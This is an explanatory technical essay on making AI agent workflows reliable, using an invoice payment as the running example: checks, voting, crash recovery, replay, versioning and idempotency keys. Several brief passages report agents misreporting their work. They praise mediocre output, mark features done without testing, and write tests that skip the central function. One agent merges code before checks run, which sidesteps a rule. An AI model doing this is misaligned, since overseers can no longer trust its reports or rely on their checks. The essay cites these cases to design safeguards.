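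In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and revised its prompt over several rounds.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the sprints. The generator now worked for more than two hours without the job being split into features, and the evaluator graded the result after the build. He kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. The evaluator also remained useful for difficult parts. In a music program that took about 4 hours and cost $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

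So with a stronger model, dividing the work into small steps mattered less, while a separate check of the result kept some of its value. The company might let a good model read an invoice, match it and propose payment in one step, but it would still want an acceptance test for the proposal.

### How much a check is worth

Suppose each of the six steps for an invoice comes out right 98% of the time, and an error in one step makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that all six are right is

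$$0.98^6 = 0.886$$

So the workflow handles 88.6% of invoices correctly, and about 6 of the 50 go wrong somewhere.

Now the company adds a check after each step. Let $w$ be the probability that a result is wrong, here 0.02, and $c$ the share of wrong results that the check catches, here 0.8. The check never rejects a correct result. When it rejects a wrong one, the worker repeats the step. Each attempt is therefore right and accepted with probability $1-w$, wrong and accepted with probability $w(1-c)$, or wrong and rejected with probability $wc$.

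The check accepts a share $1-wc$ of all attempts. Among the accepted results, the error rate is

$$\frac{w(1-c)}{1-wc} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.016} = 0.0041$$

or 0.41% per step. All six steps now succeed in 97.6% of cases, and the company can expect about one faulty invoice in the batch instead of six. Repeating work adds little to the cost, because the check rejects only 1.6% of attempts. Most of the expense comes from running the check 300 times.

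This calculation assumes that the worker has the same 98% chance of being right on the second attempt and that the check is equally likely to catch any error. Neither assumption holds when errors are correlated. If a smudge on the scan makes a 1 look like a 7, the worker may misread the account number again, and a check that reads the same scan may pass the error. Suppose half of the wrong results come from defects like this, which the worker misreads and the check misses every time. The check still catches 80% of the other errors, but the error rate per step only falls to about 1.2%, and the share of correct invoices rises to 93.0% instead of 97.6%. Even if the check caught all the other errors, 1% of steps would still be wrong.

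Correlation between the steps of one invoice has a milder effect. If errors cluster on a few messy invoices, more of the others come out entirely right, so the true share of fully correct invoices could be above 88.6%. The company still can't rely on a second reading of the same smudged invoice to catch an error.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) measured how well a similar check works in *StateAct*, a harness for agents that operate desktop software. When the main agent reports that it has finished, a separate session inspects the saved result. This session has the original instruction and access to the computer, but never sees the main agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. In a task to import 14 events into a calendar, the check found only 8 in the calendar's own data. The downloaded file contained all 14, so checking only that file would not have revealed the error.

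Over 108 tasks, the check passed 28 of 29 correct results, but it also passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Its catch rate was therefore 10.5%. With this value for $c$, the formula gives an error rate of 1.79% per step and a success rate of 89.7% over all six steps, barely better than with no check.

The 10.5% is probably too pessimistic for invoices. It counts only final verdicts, but the check had sent 28 tasks back at least once, and 6 of those ended fully correct. The tasks were also much harder than matching an invoice. The agent fully solved only 26.9% of them with the check and 23.1% without it, a difference of four tasks.

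Yang and colleagues found that the check reliably catches structural faults, such as a missing file or an unsaved edit, but does poorly with wrong values. By their count, a structural check could have caught only 14 of the faulty results that passed. The catch rate is low because a second session that reads the same source in the same way arrives at the same wrong answer, and this applies to invoices too.

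The company should therefore base its checks on evidence the worker didn't use. For example, ordinary code can compare the account number on invoice 17 with the one in the supplier database. Having a second model reread the invoice costs more, and that model works from the same smudged scan.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that takes small steps and repeated checking to an extreme. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, single models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

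MAKER makes separate model calls for each move. A call receives the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. That short text is the whole artifact. For every step, MAKER collects answers from independent calls until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. If an answer is right with probability $p$, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

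$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

The researchers required a lead of three votes. They observed roughly one wrong answer in 1,000, and at that rate the wrong answer should win about once in a billion steps. The chance of any error in the whole solution is then about 0.1%. The necessary lead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error using a small model, gpt-4.1-mini.

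If the formula held for the invoice workflow, with steps that are right 98% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes would reduce the chance of at least one error across the 300 steps from 99.8% to about 0.3%. But several things that were easy in the puzzle are hard with invoices.

The prompt contained the strategy, so the model never had to work out what to do. The position, the previous move and the strategy fully determine the next move, so the artifact is guaranteed to pass the sufficiency test. For invoice 17, by contrast, a designer has to guess which details the next step will need, and the order can change while the workflow runs. The moves are also nearly uniform and have known answers, so the researchers could estimate the error rate from a sample before paying for the full run. Software can count votes by checking whether moves match exactly, whereas two correct payment proposals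 may be worded differently.

Errors were not entirely independent even in this puzzle. One step took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, both signs that the model had become confused. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task. Apart from some early experiments with multiplying large numbers, they leave tasks in which the model has to find the strategy itself to future work.

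MAKER is good evidence that long chains of model calls can be reliable when a program can compare the answers and the state is small and complete. It is much weaker evidence about work such as matching invoices, where the hard part is deciding what belongs in the record.

### When an artifact makes things worse

A wrong choice can look more certain in an artifact than it did when the model made it. Suppose the model hesitated between orders 2231 and 2213 in step 2 and chose the wrong one. The next session receives only the chosen number, without the other order or the reasons for doubt, so the number looks as certain as the invoice total. Listing the rejected order under open questions would preserve the doubt.

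Detailed plans carry the same risk on a larger scale. In Anthropic's November harness, the first session could list hundreds of features, and later sessions had to carry out its mistaken design decisions. Anthropic told the planner in the March harness to describe the product and leave the technical details to the generator, so that an error in the specification would do less damage. Similarly, Prabaker's team tried giving the evaluator the generator's full working history but switched to a structured handover, because the generator's reasoning can pass on its misplaced confidence along with the facts.

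Artifacts also go stale. In one StateAct task, the agent had to determine the status of 40 sales contacts, and for one of them it relied on an old record that a newer email had superseded. The final check worked out all 40 statuses again from the sources and rejected the result, and the agent corrected it. Rechecking everything takes a lot of work, but for invoices the version field allows a smaller check. Before it proposes or sends a payment, the harness compares the order's current revision with the one in the match record. If the order has moved from revision 2 to revision 3, the harness sets the match's status to "out of date" and repeats step 2.

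Standing instructions need similar care. Many programming teams keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, that coding agents read at the start of a session. The UT Austin slides recommend that it contain a map of the project, the usual commands, the team's conventions and its safety rules, and that these rules be durable and current. Keeping this file current matters more than it does for most documents, because an outdated command misleads the agent in every new session until somebody corrects it.

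StateAct offers some evidence that a plan does more good than harm. Its harness stores a checklist outside the conversation and puts it back into the model's input at every turn. When Yang and colleagues switched off the checklist and compaction together, the share of fully solved tasks fell from 26.9% to 21.3%, a loss of six tasks out of 108. The drop could partly be chance, and the test can't separate the checklist's effect from compaction's.

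An artifact also causes harm when workers certify their own results. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, and that they marked features as complete without proper testing. Later sessions then skip those features because the record lists them as done. In the invoice workflow, the model should therefore only propose the status "matched", and the harness should set it after the acceptance test passes.

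This works only if the test covers what matters. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a coding agent that he told to write tests for every new behaviour. It wrote 154 tests, but none covered the central function of his application. The agent also merged its changes into the main code before the automated checks had started, so the rule against merging changes that fail a check never applied.

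Someone other than the worker should therefore write the acceptance test, or at least challenge it, as the evaluator does with a sprint contract. A model that writes its own test for invoice 17 might only check that the record contains a valid order number, in which case both 2213 and 2231 would pass.

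## Restarting from the record after a crash

Suppose the harness has saved the match between invoice 17 and purchase order 2231, and the model is writing the payment proposal when the server restarts. The results of steps 1 and 2 survive in durable storage, but the half-written proposal is lost. A new process should reuse the two saved results and start step 3 again. The three main designs for this are loading a snapshot, re-running the workflow's code against a record of earlier results, and calculating the state from an event log.

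### Loading the last checkpoint

LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, uses snapshots. A developer describes a workflow as a graph of nodes, each of which is a function that does one piece of work. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the framework saves a checkpoint each time a round of nodes finishes. The checkpoint holds the current values of the state and the names of the nodes due next. For invoice 17, recovery goes like this:

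1. After the match, LangGraph saves a checkpoint with the invoice data, the match and the name of the next node, "propose payment".
2. The server restarts while that node is running.
3. A person or another program starts the workflow again under the same run identifier, with no new input.
4. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs "propose payment" from its first line.

The company loses part of one model call. It would lose more if the developer had put reading, matching and proposing into a single node, because LangGraph resumes at the start of the interrupted node rather than at the line where it stopped. LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends wrapping each operation inside such a node in a "task", so that the framework saves each result separately.

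LlamaIndex, another framework, has no built-in checkpointer, so the developer's own code saves a snapshot when a step finishes. LlamaIndex's *Writing durable workflows* gives an example in which eight workers process 100 items and the program crashes after 60. The restarted run keeps the 60 results and repeats at most the eight items that were in progress. Any step that can run twice this way has to be safe to repeat, and a bank transfer, for example, usually isn't.

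### Re-running the code with recorded results

In the second design, the new process starts the workflow's code from the first line. Whenever the code requests a step that already has a recorded result, the runtime returns that result instead of carrying out the step:

```
function pay_invoice(invoice):
    data     = step("read",    read_invoice,    invoice)
    match    = step("match",   match_order,     data)
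    proposal = step("propose", propose_payment, match)
    ...

function step(name, action, input):
    position = position + 1
    if the log has an entry at this position:
        if entry.name is not name: stop with "replay mismatch"
        return entry.result            # recorded, so no new call
    result = action(input)             # live, may call a model
    append (position, name, result) to the log and wait for the save
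    return result
```

The counter `position` starts at 0 in every new process. In the original run, `step` runs the reading and matching steps and logs their results as entries 1 and 2. After the crash, the new process calls `pay_invoice` again and gets those two results from the log. It finds no entry 3, so it calls the model for the proposal and executes the steps after that as well.

Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* illustrates the same procedure with a pizza order. A central service keeps the log, and separate processes called workers run the code. When a worker dies partway through a task, the service waits for a timeout (10 seconds by default) and then automatically schedules the task again. Another worker fetches the log and re-runs the code with the original input, reusing recorded results until it passes the point of the crash.

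Replay works only if the code requests the same steps in the same order every time. In Temporal's counterexample, a workflow draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is at least 50. The first run draws 84, so the log records a wait. The replay draws 14 and skips the wait. The runtime then can't continue because the code's next request doesn't match the log. Temporal therefore requires workflow code to be deterministic and puts unpredictable work, including model calls, in separate functions called "activities", whose results the service records.

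### Computing the state from the log

The third design calculates the state by applying one function to each event in turn, which programmers call a fold:

$$s_n = f(s_{n-1},\ e_n)$$

Here $s_0$ is the empty starting state, $e_n$ is the $n$th event in the log, and $f$ is a fixed rule for updating the state. For invoice 17, the event "invoice read" adds the supplier and the amount, and "order matched" adds order 2231. The resulting state shows that a payment proposal is due, so the harness doesn't have to rerun the workflow's code from the start to find where to resume.

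*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built along these lines at Amazon. Only one component in each agent's process, the sequencer, writes to the log. Everything else, such as a model's reply or a finished tool call, arrives as a message in the sequencer's queue. On each pass, the sequencer writes the new messages to the log, folds the log to work out which action is due, saves a record of that action, and only then starts it.

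If the server restarts during the proposal, L3M's log already shows a model call with no reply. The next process closes that call as it would if a user had interrupted it, then continues with its ordinary passes. L3M has no separate recovery procedure, which is an advantage because code that runs only after a crash gets little testing. But Eisenach and colleagues claim only that the system recovers the conversation, not that it prevents repeated external effects.

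### Why the harness has to record the model's answers

All three designs reuse the saved match instead of asking the model for it again, because the same request can produce a different answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes two causes of this variation.

The first is deliberate. At each position in its answer, a model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software then draws a token at random with probability

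$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. As $T$ approaches zero, the token with the highest score almost always wins.

The second cause remains even at temperature zero, because the token scores can vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that a provider processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the scores for this one. The next request may also go to a different processor. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change is enough to swap them, and everything the model generates afterwards builds on the new token.

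*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a programming task at temperature zero. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then diverged. Such small differences can grow into entirely different strategies.

Repeated runs are sometimes identical. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) put 20 questions to four models five times each at temperature zero and counted the distinct sequences of actions per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0, meaning they repeated the same actions every time, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. But 100 runs per model can't rule out rare differences, and the temperature setting doesn't reliably indicate how much runs will vary. Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical sequences in over 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers then found that the service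 didn't fully apply the temperature unless they also changed another setting.

Such differences matter to a business process if they reach the final action. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested this with two models acting as clinical agents on 50 tasks. In some tasks, identical runs placed different medical orders but got the same verdict. The clinical content of the orders differed in only one of the four combinations of model and temperature, so clinical differences may be uncommon.

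Even an uncommon difference between runs is a problem for invoice 17. Suppose the log recorded only that step 2 had finished, and a restart after the manager's approval made the model repeat the match. If the model chose order 2213 this time, the manager would have approved a proposal based on a different order from the one now matched to the invoice.

### ActiveGraph's rules for replay

ActiveGraph, an open-source runtime, specifies what its users' code must and must not do for replay to work. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that folds an event log into a graph of objects, such as documents and claims. Functions called behaviors react to changes in the graph and add new events to the log.

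Under ActiveGraph's "determinism contract", a behavior has to follow three rules:

- It can't read random numbers, the clock or newly generated identifiers directly. It has to take them from the recorded event or from the runtime.
- It can't read or write anything outside the runtime except through the runtime's own functions for tools and models.
- It can't depend on shared data that changes between one firing and the next.

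For example, if the behavior that proposes payments took the date from the computer's clock, a replay the next morning would produce a different proposal. The behavior should use the timestamp of the event that triggered it.

A behavior that calls a model breaks the contract the first time it runs, because the call goes out live. Nakajima allows this, and the runtime records the response. Only replay from an existing log is deterministic, so two first runs on the same invoice may differ. In Nakajima's demonstration, two runs produced byte-identical logs of 671 events, but all 103 model calls received prerecorded responses. The demonstration therefore shows that the replay mechanism works but provides no evidence that live runs are repeatable.

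During a replay, ActiveGraph calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of each model request. The hash covers the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool descriptions and the required output format. If a recorded response has the same hash, the runtime returns it. For tools, the runtime matches the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. Identical requests have identical hashes, so a workflow that sends the same request three times and takes a vote would also need a sequence number to tell the responses apart.

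ActiveGraph has two replay modes. Permissive replay, the default when loading a run, restores the recorded events and makes a fresh call wherever a request no longer matches. Strict replay runs the behaviors again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. The runtime doesn't check the contract in advance, so a behavior that reads the clock runs normally the first time, passes permissive replay, and is caught only by strict replay. The company should run strict replays in testing, before it has to rely on them after a crash.

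Nakajima acknowledges that ActiveGraph has no checkpoints for long logs, so even a run with a million events needs a full replay. He also leaves open how to order events when several processes write at once.

### Putting the log outside the harness

None of these designs helps if the log disappears with the process, as it did in the first version of Anthropic's Managed Agents. That version kept the log and the harness in the same container as the sandbox (the environment in which Claude runs code and edits files). As a result, a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside, and an engineer had to open the container to investigate. The container often held customers' data, so Anthropic in effect couldn't debug it.

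Anthropic has now separated the session log, the harness and the sandbox, and each recovers differently. The harness writes every event to the session log with `emitEvent`. If the harness fails, the service starts a new one with `wake(sessionId)`. The new harness fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports this to Claude as a failed tool call. If Claude retries the call, the harness can build a new sandbox from a standard recipe.

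The log lets a new harness continue the conversation, but it doesn't by itself restore files that existed only in the old sandbox. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the agent's context and workspace files together at every model call, so that both return to the same moment. This doesn't cover approvals and payments, for which the runtime needs a separate record that a restore leaves untouched (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*).

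Saving every event takes little time. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2026) describes a toolkit for coding agents that combines an event log with a small state file. The state file holds settings and status. The harness writes each event to its own file, so it never has to rewrite the history. To resume, the harness loads the state file, replays the events and continues from the last one it processed.

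| Operation | Median | 95th percentile | Longest conversation (358 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one event | 0.20 ms | 0.31 ms | not given |
| Replay all events | 4.1 ms | 9.7 ms | 18.9 ms |
| Replay and search for tool calls without a result | 7.4 ms | 14.9 ms | 32.1 ms |

In Wang and colleagues' table, full crash recovery took 32.1 milliseconds for the longest conversation. They state that recovery takes under 20 milliseconds, but that figure covers only the replay. Both times are negligible beside a model call, which typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

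The figures come from running 39,870 events from 433 recorded programming conversations through the toolkit's code for storing files on a local disk, not from crashing live agents. They therefore leave out the time it takes to notice a failure, start a new process and rebuild the sandbox. A database on another server would also add network delays. The measurements are still good evidence that reading and writing the log isn't the slow part of recovery.

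In a 15-day comparison with real users, the new version of OpenHands also had fewer failures caused by its own software (30.0 per 1,000 conversations, compared with 78.0 for the old version). Most of the errors that disappeared had come from communication between servers, which the redesign removed, so the event log probably contributed little to the improvement.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on writing, and saving too rarely wastes time on repeated work. Suppose a save takes $C$ seconds, a failure occurs every $M$ seconds on average, and the harness saves every $T$ seconds. For each second of work, it spends $C/T$ seconds on saving. A crash comes on average halfway between two saves and costs $T/2$ seconds of work, or $T/(2M)$ for each second. The total,

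$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M},$$

is smallest when

$$T = \sqrt{2CM}$$

This is Young's approximation, a 1974 formula for how often to save checkpoints of a long computation. If each save takes 1 millisecond and there is one failure a day (86,400 seconds), the formula gives an interval of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.001 \times 86{,}400}$, or about 13 seconds, between saves. With the 0.20-millisecond save time measured for OpenHands, the interval is about 6 seconds. Both are within the usual range for a single model call, so saving after every call is close to optimal.

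By the same formula, saving and repeated work together take about 13 seconds a day at the optimum. If the company saved only every five minutes, the total would be about two and a half minutes a day, which is negligible in a workflow that waits two days for a manager.

The formula omits the stronger reasons to save after every step. It counts only time, but repeating a step can also cost money, change the model's answer or pay a supplier twice. The formula also assumes that a harness can save at any moment, but half a model answer is rarely worth keeping. It treats failures as random, although software updates cause many restarts and the company can schedule those.

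By default, LangGraph writes the full value of every part of the state at each checkpoint, so saving gets slower as a conversation grows. A newer option, still in beta, stores only the changes.

Another choice is whether the harness waits for each save to finish. LangGraph's "sync" mode waits before it starts the next step. Its "async" mode saves while the next step runs, so a crash can lose the checkpoint. The "exit" mode saves only when the run ends or pauses for a person. For reading and matching invoices, "async" would be adequate, since the worst outcome is a repeated model call. Before a payment, the company needs "sync" so that the approval is recorded before the money moves.

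### Whether checkpoints amount to durable execution

LangChain tells developers who use LangGraph with a checkpointer that "you already have durable execution enabled". Vendors of dedicated workflow runtimes disagree. In *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution*, Schneider (2026) calls LangGraph's checkpoints save points and says the developer must still notice a crash, restart the run and prevent duplicates. His employer, Diagrid, promotes Dapr Workflows, a competing runtime. Van Dongen (2026) argues similarly in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, on the blog of Restate, which sells a hosted version of its own runtime.

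Their first complaint is that nobody notices the failure. A checkpointer is part of the program that crashed, so it can't restart that program. If the server goes down on Friday evening, invoice 17 could stay matched but unpaid until someone looks at it on Monday. Under LangChain's own instructions, recovery requires a caller to run the workflow again with the same identifier.

Another complaint is that two processes may resume the same run. For example, a process that was presumed dead may start running again after its replacement has started, and both may then work on invoice 17. Van Dongen's remedy is to give each attempt a higher number than the last and have the log reject entries from older attempts. According to Schneider, LangGraph's open-source library has no such protection.

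The vendors also object to the coarse restart. Van Dongen describes a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, a restart from the checkpoint repeats all three actions. This objection is weaker because LangGraph's tasks let a developer record each action separately, although the developer has to remember to use them.

Part of the dispute is over what "durable execution" means. If it means that completed work survives, a checkpointer provides it, except in LangGraph's "exit" mode, which LangChain says can't recover from a crash mid-run. LangGraph's library alone doesn't provide it if the runtime itself must detect the failure and continue, as Temporal's does.

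The vendors' criticisms are specific, and readers can check several against LangChain's documentation. Their conclusion that serious workflows need a dedicated runtime is less well supported. They have an obvious interest in it, and neither post reports how often checkpoint-based workflows fail in practice. Developers can already combine the two approaches, although Schneider argues that the frameworks would need a fundamental redesign to close the gap. LlamaIndex supports a plugin that records each step in a database and resumes crashed workflows. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* lets a LangGraph workflow run on Temporal, which then handles durability.

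For 50 invoices, the company could probably manage with checkpoints, a scheduled program that looks for unfinished runs every few minutes, and a database lock that lets only one process work on an invoice at a time. Van Dongen warns that home-made systems like this are complex and error-prone. This is a bigger concern for a company with thousands of runs that each wait days for a person, because it would have much more code to maintain.

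### When the code, the prompt or the model changes

Suppose the new process has finished the proposal for invoice 17 and the workflow is waiting for the manager. Meanwhile, the company releases a new version of the workflow that compares the supplier's bank account with the previous one before proposing a payment. If the server then restarts, the re-run code requests "check account" at position 3, where the log has "propose", and the replay stops because the two steps don't match.

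Temporal treats such a mismatch as a temporary fault and keeps retrying, so the workflow stays stuck until a developer fixes the code. Resetting the run to a point before the change also gets it moving again, but Temporal warns in a tutorial that this loses model calls already paid for.

Temporal's *Versioning* describes several ways to avoid the problem. With patching, the new code contains both versions and uses a marker in the log to choose between them. New runs record the marker and take the new path, and runs without it take the old one. Once no old runs remain, the developer deletes the old path and then the marker. A developer can also copy the whole workflow under a new name, or test the new code against logs of earlier runs before releasing it. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* describes pinning, which keeps each run on the version of the code where it started. Workers for the old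 version keep running until those runs finish.

Patching and pinning keep old runs going by leaving them on the old path. Companies usually want this, but here it would let invoice 17 go through without the new account check. For a safety check, repeating the proposal may well be worth another model call.

After a code change, the new code may load an old checkpoint without an error but misread it, which can be worse than a detected mismatch. Van Dongen gives the example of a fraud tool that used to score transactions from 0 to 10 and now scores them from 0 to 100. An agent that saved a score of 10, the highest risk under the old version, would read it as safe under the new one. If the new invoice code expected amounts in cents, a saved amount of 4800 would become 48 euros. Computing the state from a log carries the same risk, because a changed update rule $f$ can produce a different state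 from the same events. Checkpoints and events should therefore include the version of the code that wrote them.

A changed prompt can also go unnoticed. Temporal compares the sequence of requested steps, so if the company rewrites the matching prompt but keeps the same steps, the replay reuses the old answer. Reusing it is correct for recovery, but someone testing the new prompt could mistake the old answer for a new one. In ActiveGraph, the new prompt changes the hash, so permissive replay makes a fresh call and strict replay reports the difference. To try a new prompt, a developer can fork the run, which copies the log up to a chosen event and continues separately. If the change comes at step 150 of 200, only the steps from 150 on need new calls.

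Replay can continue after a provider retires a model because it uses the recorded answers. But ActiveGraph includes the model's name in the hash it uses to match requests to those answers. If the company replaces the old name throughout its settings, the earlier requests no longer match, and a permissive replay may send finished steps to the new model. The company should keep the old name for the recorded steps and switch models only where live work resumes.

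Even a complete log may not be enough to reproduce a request exactly. L3M adds short notes for each type of model just before it sends a request and doesn't store them in the log. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the request also requires those notes and the version of the software that assembled it. Recovering invoice 17 doesn't require rebuilding the request, because the harness needs only the recorded match and proposal.

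## Actions that cannot safely be repeated

The manager has approved invoice 17, and the harness asks the bank to transfer 4,800 euros. The call times out after 30 seconds without a reply. The request may never have reached the bank, or it may still be waiting in a queue. The bank may also have made the transfer but lost the connection before replying. The harness gets the same timeout in all three cases.

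Replaying the log restores the workflow's own state, but the log contains no result for this payment. *Agent libOS* (2026) points out that a correctness proof for Durable Functions, a durable-execution system, excludes external calls because repeating one can produce a visible duplicate.

### Neither order of writing and acting is safe

Suppose the harness writes "invoice 17 paid" and then sends the transfer. If it crashes in between, the record shows a payment that the supplier never gets. If it sends the transfer first and crashes before writing the entry, the invoice is still listed as unpaid, and the new process pays it again. The company can't put both steps in one all-or-nothing database transaction because the record is in its own database and the money is at the bank.

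The stricter rule of recording an action both before and after taking it helps here. If the process crashes after recording "payment started" but before recording "paid", the log correctly shows that the payment may or may not have gone out. The new process still has to find out whether it did.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses an invoice payment to show what can happen if software acts without finding out whether its first request succeeded. If it sends the payment again, the supplier may be paid twice. If it assumes the payment succeeded, the supplier may get nothing. If it requests a refund to be safe, it may reclaim money it never paid. Databases that share a transaction can resolve this uncertainty with a recovery protocol. An outside service usually runs no such protocol with its customers, so the software can't resolve the uncertainty unless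 the service provides a way to do so, such as a status lookup or a safe way to repeat the request.

### Intent, key, result, reconciliation

An idempotency key is an identifier that the harness sends with a request so that the receiving service carries it out at most once. The bank stores the key together with the result of the transfer. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored result and moves no more money. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), the payment company Stripe also rejects a repeated key if the details of the payment have changed. With such a bank, the payment of invoice 17 goes like this:

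1. The harness creates a key, "invoice-17-payment-1", and saves it with the payee, account and amount in an entry marked "payment started".
2. It sends the transfer request with that key.
3. When the bank replies, the harness saves the bank's reference and the status "paid".
4. After a timeout or restart, the harness looks for payments that have a start but no result, and reconciles each one. Reconciliation means asking the outside service what happened before deciding whether to retry.

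The harness has to save the key before it sends the request. Otherwise, a new process might have to generate another key, and the bank would treat its request as a separate payment.

If the bank reports a completed transfer, the harness saves the reference and notifies the supplier. If the bank confirms that the transfer failed permanently, the harness can try again with a new key, "invoice-17-payment-2", because the bank might return the earlier failure if the harness reuses the old key. If the bank can't find the transfer or lists it as pending, the harness may resend the request, but only with the old key.

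Keys also expire. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) assumes a service that keeps them for 24 hours. If a bank did the same, a payment that timed out on Friday evening would have no protection against duplication by Monday morning.

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the service guarantees that repeating the request with the same key will have no further effect, or if reliable evidence shows that the original request ended without an effect and can't have one later. A search that finds no transfer isn't enough, because the transfer may be pending or the bank's list may be out of date. Their scoring table, adapted here to invoice 17, shows how much the supplier would end up with.

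| What the harness does after the timeout | The transfer failed for good | The transfer is still in the queue | The bank has paid, but its list is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends again with the same key | 4,800 euros | 4,800 euros | 4,800 euros |
| Sends again with a new key | 4,800 euros | 9,600 euros | 9,600 euros |
| Leaves the payment open | 0 euros | 4,800 euros | 4,800 euros |
| Records it as paid | 0 euros | 4,800 euros | 4,800 euros |

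Resending with a new key works in the first case, but only by luck, because the harness couldn't tell which case it was in. Leaving the payment open moves the same money as recording it as paid, but anyone reading the record can see that the outcome is still unresolved.

### Why checking first is not enough

Li proves that when the service takes no keys and the original request may still be on its way, searching the bank's list of transfers and paying again only if invoice 17 isn't there can't guarantee exactly one payment.

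The proof compares two cases. In one, the original request never takes effect. In the other, it takes effect after a delay of $\delta$. Suppose the harness follows a procedure that always completes the payment within a time $T$ in the first case, and the bank's list runs behind by a lag of $\lambda$. The only way to complete the payment in the first case is to send the request again, so the harness must do this before $T$ is up. Now suppose that in the second case

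$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

Every search gives the same result in both cases until the harness sends its second request, so the harness sends that request in both. The delayed original then takes effect as well, and the supplier has 9,600 euros.

For example, a harness might always finish within 10 minutes, using a list that is 2 minutes behind. If the bank takes 15 minutes to process the original request, the payment won't be on the list when the harness checks, however carefully it searches. The harness then sends a second request, and the supplier is paid twice.

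If the longest possible delay, $\Delta$, is known, the harness can avoid this by waiting $\Delta + \lambda$ before it checks. Li notes that few services document such a limit. The harness can also ask a person when the outcome stays uncertain, but then it won't always finish by itself.

Li's other proposition is that keys solve the problem. Suppose the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The harness can then send the same request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. No more than one copy takes effect because they all carry the same key, including the delayed original, and the harness keeps sending until the service confirms that one has. The argument assumes that the service eventually replies and keeps the key until it does.

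### How agents handle uncertain actions

Li measured how often agents duplicate actions in LIMBO, a test environment with six simulated services for tasks such as charging customers, sending email and deploying software. LIMBO injects a fault into a chosen action. At the end, a program compares what the services carried out with what the task required. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal harness and three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI).

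The results for the six most capable models depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | What the agent sees | What happened | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | A timeout | The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | A server error | The service acted anyway | 8% |
| Late request | A timeout | The service acted 90 seconds after the agent sent the request | 56% |
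| Double delivery | Success | The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

After a timeout, these models usually looked up whether the action had gone through. That works when only the acknowledgement was lost, because the lookup shows the completed action. When the request is late, the lookup shows nothing and the agent sends it again. Some agents waited first, but all 123 that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a list that was a few minutes out of date, and they counted that lag from the error when they needed to count from the moment the service acted, which they couldn't know. With double delivery, the agent receives a success message and has no reason to check, so only a key sent in advance can help.

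Agents duplicated actions more often when the lookup was unreliable than when there was none. They duplicated 28% to 31% of actions that they could look up but that took no keys, compared with 13% of actions they couldn't look up at all. When they had no lookup, they usually asked a simulated operator, who knew the true outcome.

Using a better model prevented only some duplicate actions. After a lost acknowledgement, two weaker models duplicated 18% of actions, compared with 0.5% for the leading models. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of late requests, while the other five leading models duplicated between 46% and 72%. With double delivery, all six leading models had duplication rates of 74% or 75%.

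Li then changed the services so that every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted a key. Across four models, this cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agent reused the original key in 432 retries of late requests, and none produced a duplicate, but this mostly reflects how Li programmed the services. The more informative result is that the agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

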